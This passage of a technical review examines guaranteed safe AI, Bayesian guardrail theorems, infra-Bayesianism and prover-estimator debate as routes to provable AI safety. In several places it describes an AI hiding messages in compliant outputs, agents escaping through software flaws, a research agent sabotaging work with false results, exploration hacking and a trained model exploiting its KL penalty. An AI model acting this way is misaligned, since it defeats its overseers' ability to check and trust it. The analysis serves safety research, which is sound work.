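Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a testing library used by about a million developers, have made the most detailed criticisms of guaranteed safe AI. Neither opposes formal verification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes the method and objects to inflated claims about it.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so any guarantee about an AI in the physical world is really about a rough approximation of that world. Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be completely true even though it doesn't give the temperature, and a proof that relies only on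 such claims doesn't need perfect measurements of the initial conditions.

This answer works for the thermostat, whose proof needs no weather forecast. But a bound wide enough to be true may be too wide to prove anything. If the owner assumes that the room loses at most 5 degrees a minute, the assumption is almost certainly true, but the proof fails because the heater adds only 1 degree a minute. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that any bound is both true and useful for the systems people worry about, and in a comment on Ammann's reply he calls the idea that such bounds are feasible "risible". The answer depends on the system, so nobody can settle the question in general. The only convincing evidence would be a world model for a hard case that survives attempts to break it.

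Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does little to show that such a model could be used in a safety proof. The AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of weights that nobody can read. An attacker also needs to predict only the course of events it is trying to bring about, while a safety proof has to cover every possible course of events.

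**Biology.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that an AI could verify that the risk from a given DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a related paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark, which he reads as proposing that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He says this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

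Ammann replies that a cautious test needs much less than a full simulation. It could check only whether any of a virus's proteins would let it enter human cells, and reject everything that might, including some useful gene therapies. This is far more manageable but, as Ammann accepts, still beyond current science. It would also miss harm that doesn't depend on a virus getting into a cell by itself. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark always meant a safety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others.

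Omohundro's version is much more plausible, because it is a claim about a machine that engineers design. It is also a much weaker theorem, because the board must judge whether the permitted sequences are safe, and the proof doesn't help with that. Still, a machine that provably makes only sequences on a good list would be a large improvement on machines that make any sequence requested.

Dickson says that advocates mostly promise a failure rate of zero, and that he would not object to rough estimates. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows upper limits on the probability of failure. Ammann adds that a proven limit of 1% is neither a certainty nor a mere estimate. That is true, but the limit is proven only relative to the world model, so if the model's probabilities are estimates, the 1% is an estimate too.

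Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Combining a monitor with a proof makes sense as engineering, because the monitor checks the assumption the proof depends on. But describing the system to the public as "guaranteed safe" suggests that it needs no monitor.

According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to analyze. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but reply that analyzing the weights is unnecessary because the gatekeeper checks the model's outputs instead. This reply works if someone can state formally what a good output is. For example, an AI that plans power flow through an electrical grid could submit each plan with a proof that no line will overload. An AI that advises a patient can't provide a comparable proof, and Ammann concedes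 that natural language is too open for the approach and that the approach isn't suitable for building safe chatbots.

An AI trying to deceive people could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an output that meets the specification. Ammann's solution is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. But few practical problems have only one acceptable answer. There are usually many good plans for a grid, for example, and Ammann suggests a looser limit on how much freedom the AI has in choosing among them. One commenter reasonably asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within these limits.

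**Help from AI.** Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at proving theorems, but argued that the hard parts are modelling and specification, and that AI would help with these only when it was so powerful that the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to help people write and criticise models much sooner. AI has since improved at proving theorems faster than either argument required. There is less evidence about modelling. Claude's specifications for the 123 libraries give Ammann some support, but they describe how software behaves and relied on tests that people had already written, so they don't show that AI can write a trustworthy model of a hospital or an economy.

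Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether the proof describes the system they are connected to. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. Part of this now exists. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but generating proofs has an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor.

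FlashProve answers Dickson's question about identity but not the one about safety, since it can prove a harmful model's identity just as well. It also has its own matching problem, because Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the running code agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Hatfield-Dodds added the most persuasive criticism in his comment on Ammann's reply. Advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether guaranteed safe AI is feasible, but about the dangers of powerful general AI when they discuss why it matters. He called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair less than a year after the original paper, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked. Its Safeguarded AI programme was paying researchers to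 develop a world-modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty.

Ammann's best answer is that narrow successes could make AI less dangerous in general. If power grids, water supplies and widely used software had proofs against intrusion, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to do damage. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but doesn't regard it as an AI safety agenda. The July incident suggests that he separates the two too sharply, because the agents escaped through flaws in ordinary software. But secure software wouldn't stop an AI from causing harm through actions it is allowed to take, such as talking to people.

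Dalrymple and colleagues propose learning the world model from data in domains that no one can model by hand. They acknowledge that learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, where a safety proof matters most. To address this, they suggest keeping many candidate models, weighting each by how well it explains the evidence, and requiring that an action be safe across them.

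## Bayesian guarantees and the truth among the hypotheses

The weighted candidate models that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest are a form of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which has a prior weight and assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. After each observation, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are the posterior, and the learner predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

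Unlike error bounds drawn from samples, theorems about Bayesian learners don't require i.i.d. data. Nearly all of them instead assume realizability, meaning that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero.

### A limited total error

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Because the learner's average includes the truth with weight w, the learner gives any sequence at least w times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* splits this logarithm into a sum with one term for each step. On average, each term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's prediction at that step, so

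expected total divergence ≤ ln(1/w).

Suppose w is 2^−1000, the weight that a prior based on program length would give to a world that a 1,000-bit program describes. The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so even for this tiny weight it is 1000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats, over all time. If the world is deterministic, the learner uses up at least 0.693 nats of the bound whenever it gives the correct observation a probability below one half, so it can do this at most 1,000 times.

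This bound depends on averaging over hypotheses. For a learner that predicts with its single best hypothesis, the corresponding bound is exponentially worse because it grows with 1/w, about 10^301 here. According to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, that bound can't be improved in general.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a car's brakes. One, with a weight of 999 in 1,000, is that they work every day. The other, with a weight of 1 in 1,000, is that they work until they fail on day 5,000. If the second is true, the hypotheses agree for 4,999 days, so the weights don't change. On day 5,000 the learner gives the failure a probability of 1 in 1,000, and this one error accounts for the entire ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, that the bound allows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*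 (2011) adds that in a deterministic world the error is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t, but day 5,000 can be one of the exceptions. A single error of this size may be tolerable in weather forecasting, but it can be fatal in driving.

The limit also applies only to the average total over possible histories. For two equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is 0.69 nats, but a formula in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) implies that some pairs have at least a 1% chance of a total above 4.2 nats.

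### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 0.2 or of 0.9. The KL divergence of the truth from each is:

- 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats for 0.2
- 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats for 0.9

Each toss therefore favours 0.2 by about 0.29 nats on average. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, a learner that began with equal weights has odds of about 3 trillion to 1 in favour of 0.2. It would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and would lose an average of 30 cents on each ticket bought at that price. Its total error also grows without limit, by 0.22 nats a toss.

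In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that when the true hypothesis is not among those considered and the data are i.i.d., the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. They also describe a learner that never settles because it considers only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, so chance runs of heads and tails push the learner close to certainty about each of them infinitely often.

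The posterior can't reveal the problem, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other. Someone outside the learner could find it easily by comparing the hypotheses' predictions with the data. If the probability of heads were 0.2, then 1,000 tosses would give about 200 heads, and 500 would be practically impossible. Evidence can therefore refute realizability but not prove it, and the check works only for errors that show up in the data. If every hypothesis is wrong only about an emergency that hasn't happened yet, they will all pass the check.

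Part of the guarantee still holds, because the learner's total loss is at most ln(1/v) nats more than that of any hypothesis with prior weight v. In the coin example, its total loss is at most 0.69 nats more than that of someone who always predicts with 0.2, which is a weak guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this bound covers only predictions, and that the existing optimality results for actions require realizability.

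A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to contain the truth. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight, so it needs to assume only that the world is computable, but no computer can run it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that no set small enough to compute with can contain a complete description of the real world, because the world includes the learner and other systems at least as complex. If that is right, realizability is false for any learner that engineers could build and deploy in the open world, and the theorems below are useful only to the extent that they remain true when realizability holds approximately.

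### A guardrail built from cautious hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that rejects actions whose probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper limit that a learner could compute. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote may go against that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the correct one. The learner can drop theories that the evidence has made implausible, as long as it never drops the correct one.

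For i.i.d. data, the theorem guarantees that after some number of observations N, the theory that maximises posterior weight times predicted harm never underestimates the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give N, so nobody using the guardrail could tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

The second theorem covers any kind of data and applies from the first step. The learner ranks its theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × w, where w is again the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true probability at every time and for every action. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the posterior weight of the truth doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity that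 doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, so the posterior weight of the truth probably never falls below δ × w.

The theorem therefore assumes that someone knows a positive lower bound on w. If w is at least 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000. For the 1,000-bit world, α would have to be about 10^−303, and a committee that admits theories with so little weight will almost always include one that predicts disaster from whatever action is proposed. The caution needed here depends on w itself, whereas prediction error depends on the logarithm of w. More data may not help, because a theory that has agreed with the truth so far but predicts disaster from a new action loses no weight until someone tries that action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem.

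The guardrail rejects an action when it is unsure whether the action is safe. In the experiment, an agent chose among ten options whose average rewards depended on an unknown string of ten bits, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction. Deaths also depended on how much risk the guardrail tolerated. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying, and at that setting even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths. The truth was one of 1,024 equally weighted possibilities, so the experiment tests how much reward the agent loses to caution and doesn't test the assumption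 of realizability.

A small α helps when data can't identify the true theory. "Harm has occurred" and "the sensors have recorded harm" make the same predictions while the sensors work, and if the sensors ever fail, the data will favour the wrong theory. With a small α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

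### Learners that ask for help

A learner that only rejects actions may end up doing nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the agent a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. The agent collects world-models in order of probability until they cover a share β of its posterior, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It defers to the mentor if that worst-case reward is zero, or if the mentor is predicted to do considerably better under a world-model and a model of the mentor that are both drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

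Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The constant c compares this with the weight of a doomed copy, in which everything is the same until E happens and all rewards are zero from then on. Nothing the agent observes before E can distinguish the two, so the doomed copy keeps its share of the posterior. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models considered, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero.

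The theorem doesn't require anyone to specify E, which is impressive because the worst accidents may be ones nobody thought of. But it assumes that the set of models contains both the truth and its doomed copies, and β has to be extremely close to 1. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10^−11. The theorem also treats good and bad events alike, so an agent this cautious would leave the first use of a new medicine to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero, but they don't say how soon. They note that limits on the total reward lost are impossible in general, because some worlds contain inescapable traps.

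*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same idea to a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. The learner keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator, selected with a threshold α as in the guardrail, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if one model assigns 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to accelerating, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the learner brakes with probability 0.6, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

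If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set with prior weight w, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it stays there, the learner can't give any action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the learner in charge. They also prove a bound on how often the learner asks the demonstrator. With A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is at most A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

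With two actions, w at 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, that limit is about 5 × 10^19. A learner that acted once a second could ask every time for over a trillion years without exceeding it. The learner asked far less often in a simulation of a travel agent recommending restaurants. With about half a million possible demonstrators, it asked around 487 times in 32,768 steps and never lost a client in 20 runs. The true demonstrator was again in the set by design. Cohen and colleagues name the need to include the true demonstrator and the choice of α as the main weaknesses of their results. They think it plausible that a good approximation to the demonstrator would be enough, but have not proved it.

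Ordinary Bayesian imitation doesn't offer the same protection, even when the truth is among the hypotheses. When developers train a language model to earn reward, they usually penalize its KL divergence from a base model that imitates people. Suppose people would never take some action, but the base model can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000. The base model still imitates people almost perfectly. A system that always takes the action has infinite KL divergence from people, but its divergence from the base model is only ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats.

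*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap persists however much the imitator learns. After a simple but unprecedented event, an ideal Bayesian imitator must still give some weight to the possibility that people will start doing something simple and quite different. How far a system must diverge from the imitator to exploit that weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the behaviour. More data only makes new events slightly harder to find. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, the base model still gave some probability to simple behaviours, and the trained system exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and the experiment didn't establish that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in practice. They propose penalising divergence from the imitator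 that asks for help instead, because it never takes an action that a top model rules out. Nobody yet has a version that could be tested at this scale.

### An optimality that every policy has

AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It satisfies realizability in any computable world, since every such environment has a prior weight above zero. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal: no other policy, or rule for choosing actions, does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

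Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival supposedly beats a given policy, the two must choose different actions at some point in some history. There is a computable environment that leads to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that chooses the first policy's action and nothing to any other agent. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't beat the first policy. Hutter's Pareto optimality theorem is correct but vacuous, because its conclusion is true of every policy, including one that does nothing.

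Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI can behave very badly if it has a bad prior. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this penalty, so it keeps following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. For example, if the policy guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest incorrectly, AIXI will do the same and score 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2.

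The truth has a positive weight in this prior, so realizability isn't enough to guarantee good actions. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of actions it takes, but not of actions it never tries. The threat is much like the doomed copies that keep Cohen and Hutter's agent safe. That agent can learn that a threat is false when its mentor tries the forbidden action and nothing bad happens, but AIXI has no mentor. An agent could explore more instead, but Leike and Hutter point out that the known method requires actions that the agent expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward.

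Leike and Hutter agree that their dogmatic priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. For prediction, switching programming languages changes the error bound only by a constant. No such result holds for AIXI's actions, so a guarantee about them requires an argument for the particular prior.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to avoid assuming realizability. It allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis about a sequence of coin tosses has to give a probability to every toss, but an infra-Bayesian one could be "every second toss lands heads, and the others may land either way". Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner doesn't assign probabilities within the set. Aryal and colleagues call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning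 uncertainty with no grounds for choosing a prior. The learner judges each plan by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the best such result.

Suppose the hypothesis about the fair coin is that heads has some probability between 0.2 and 0.9. Tails then has a probability of at least 0.1, so the learner will pay at most 10 cents for the ticket that pays $1 on tails. Unlike the Bayesian learner, it never overpays, but it turns down the ticket at 40 cents even though the ticket is worth 50 cents on average.

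The learner still has to assume that the set contains the truth. If heads had a probability of 0.95, the ticket would be worth 5 cents and the learner might pay 10. This assumption is much weaker than realizability, because a set can leave open everything nobody knows how to model. Its failure is also less serious in this example, where a truth slightly outside the range makes the guarantee slightly wrong on each toss. But no finite number of tosses could prove the assumption.

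Learning from evidence is more complicated than in the Bayesian case, because simply discarding the possibilities that an observation ruled out could change the learner's worst case and make it abandon a plan that had been best from the start. Infra-Bayesianism therefore attaches two numbers to each distribution in the set, a scale and an offset. Suppose a distribution gave the actual observation a probability of 0.6, and the plan would have earned an average of 0.5 if something else had been observed. Before rescaling, the update reduces the scale from 1 to 0.6 and adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the offset, so the value of what didn't happen still counts when plans are compared. When each set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

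Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first learning agent of this kind. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the rewards accordingly. Both tests are single decisions with a few possible outcomes, and the agent was designed to do well in the worst case, so the experiments mainly show that the mathematics can be turned into a working program. Kosoy continued the theory in a 2025 paper on imprecise bandits, which are repeated choices among options with uncertain rewards. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites that paper.

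Choosing the sets is the hard part, because a narrow set may leave out the truth and a wide one may contain, for every available action, a world in which that action is disastrous. The worst case is then equally bad for every action, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another.

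## Debate training and the assumption of equilibrium

The theorems about Bayesian learners describe ideal systems, so a developer who wants their guarantees has to build something close to the ideal. Theorems about debate can apply to ordinary neural networks, because they concern the rules of a training game and do not specify how the players work. They show that honesty is the winning strategy, given assumptions about the questions and the judge. To conclude that a trained system is honest, one must also assume that training found that strategy.

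### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Training a model on scores from people or another model stops working once the trained model's outputs are too complicated for the scorer to assess. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable models argue about an answer, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. One model writes the change and another, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, the writer traces through the function to defend it, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs, which the judge can look up without understanding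 the rest of the change.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both debaters always find their best moves, a judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate to settle any question that a circuit of s logic gates could answer. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

Because real debaters have limited computing power, one of them can make an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into parts so that neither side can find out which part is false. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can find out with a quick test that the number isn't prime. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but to identify it he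 would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he picks an interval at random, Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue until he has picked five times, his chance of ending on a false claim is 1 in 100,000. Obfuscated arguments also came up in early experiments with human debaters.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting Bob express uncertainty. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. In the example, Bob can state that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain that the number isn't prime, although he gives each claim a 90% probability of being true.

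Alice has to find a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she says 90% is too low for some claim, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Because she can't tell which claim is false either, she breaks even on average: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The full protocol works as follows, with a number ρ that sets the stakes and a depth d:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
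2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims. A random draw from it makes each subclaim true or false, and these values determine whether the current claim would be true (1) or false (0).
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
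5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with a stake ρ times as large.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. If ρ is 2 and d is 5, the opening is worth 1/64 and the stakes rise from 1/32 to 1 over the six rounds. The stakes have to rise because Bob could lie in the early rounds. He must eventually contradict his earlier probabilities or face human judgement, and an honest Alice then wins back more than she has lost.

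Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about this game. The completeness theorem concerns questions for which Alice can find a stable breakdown and answer every subclaim in it. On these, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. The soundness theorem guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

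Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount as comparable to Alice's, but it grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him, because it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers.

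### What stability requires

A breakdown of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρδ, however the errors are related.

Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The conclusion can therefore be wrong at most four times as often as the individual studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 99 necessary steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 99. The protocol therefore suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen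 and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the rest.

Debate needs stability for completeness but not for soundness. If Alice knows only unstable breakdowns of a question, Bob can defeat her even when she is right, so the debate rejects true answers. The limit on the reward she can get from false answers still holds. Debate therefore needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, as long as developers discard the answers it rejects. Training gives Alice little reason to be right on such questions, so her answers to them deserve no trust.

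An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the conditional probabilities of the subclaims, while the corrected version, dated July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake. De Millo and colleagues thought confidence in a theorem should develop this way, but anyone who used the guarantee before the correction relied on an unproved claim.

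### How close to equilibrium training must get

Another theorem combines completeness and soundness. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds. The equilibrium is α-approximate if neither player could raise its average payoff by more than α by changing strategy, given that Bob would respond to any change Alice made.

Let γ be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly. Bob is within α of his best response, so by soundness Alice earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α. An honest Alice would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where ε allows for questions on which the conditions of the completeness theorem fail. The actual Alice must be within α of that. Putting these together gives

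γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1).

Each player contributes one α to the total. The theorem sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1) and requires α to be smaller than η, so the total is less than 5ε.

With ρ = 2 and d = 5, the last term is 128α. If α is 0.01, the term is 1.28 and the bound is trivial. If α is 0.0001, the term adds about 1.3 percentage points to the bound. Training has to get this close to equilibrium because an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/64, or about 0.016, and a shortfall of 0.01 is most of that. With ρ = 4, as in the drug example, an α of 0.0001 adds about 82 percentage points.

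The other conditions are just as strict. For an error rate below 5% with ρ = 2, ε must be 1%, Alice may be unable to answer the subclaims on only about 1 question in 6,400, and her breakdowns may be unstable on only about 1 in 6,400. The 2ε term may also be slightly too low, because it assumes that Alice can lose at most about 1 on a failing question. The stakes add up to almost 2, so that term might have to be nearer 4ε, though the term in α would stay the same.

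Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff. If she earns v and Bob is within α of his best response, soundness implies that she answers at least a fraction ρ^(d+1) × (v − η − α) of the questions correctly. This bound doesn't require stability or any assumption about how well Alice plays.

It does require Bob to play well. Suppose Bob always agrees with Alice's answer and gives matching probabilities to her subclaims. She earns the full 1/64 at the opening, then says "about right" in every round and loses nothing. This is the payoff an honest Alice is guaranteed, but every answer could be wrong. To notice the problem, developers would have to know that a better Bob was possible, and the recorded debates don't contain one.

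### A safety case with four claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what developers would have to show besides the theorems. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. They would have to defend four claims:

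1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. In use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, because training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The evidence for equilibrium is partly a proof that good players exist and partly the observation that further training brings little improvement. But training can level off even when a very different strategy would do much better. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main reason this might happen, though they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

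The claim about mistakes rests on comparing debate with a process, too large to carry out, in which the debaters pursue every argument and human judges rule on every branch. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but a separate argument is needed that the process finds the truth. It could fail to, for example, if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches, because a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

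Systematic human errors are another danger because, unlike random mistakes, which should average out over training, they persist. Stability limits the damage only loosely, since an error can grow by a factor of ρ at each of the d levels. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, if judges are wrong about each final claim with probability 0.1%, the main answer could be wrong with probability up to 3.2%. If they are wrong with probability 3%, the limit rises to 96%, which is too high to be useful.

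Continued training is meant to deal with changes in the agent's work. Regret here means how much worse the agent does in total than an aligned agent would. Let c be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of training, and T the total number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most

c × k × √T + c × ε′ × T.

The first part is the loss from adapting, and the second comes from mistakes that the training signal doesn't catch. If c is 1, k is 100 and ε′ is 1%, then after a million decisions the two parts are 100,000 and 10,000. After 100 million decisions both are a million, and from then on the second is larger. The loss from adapting becomes negligible per decision, but the agent may keep making mistakes in 1% of its decisions forever.

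This is acceptable when c is small, such as the loss from a wasted experiment. It offers no protection when one decision could cause a disaster, and Buhl and colleagues claim it only for low-stakes uses.

Buhl and colleagues argue that the research agent is such a use because sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, more than the agent can take in one run. If a run consists of 10,000 actions and 1% are bad, the agent takes about 100 bad actions, so the argument holds only if sabotage requires well over 100. They sensibly assume that the agent uses every mistake as harmfully as it can. Experts estimate the minimum by imagining how an agent might cheat, and it applies only if the agent can't coordinate across runs.

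Honest answers may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater with several correct arguments can choose among them to convey something beyond the verdict.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. They present it mainly as a way to identify missing evidence.

### Exploration hacking

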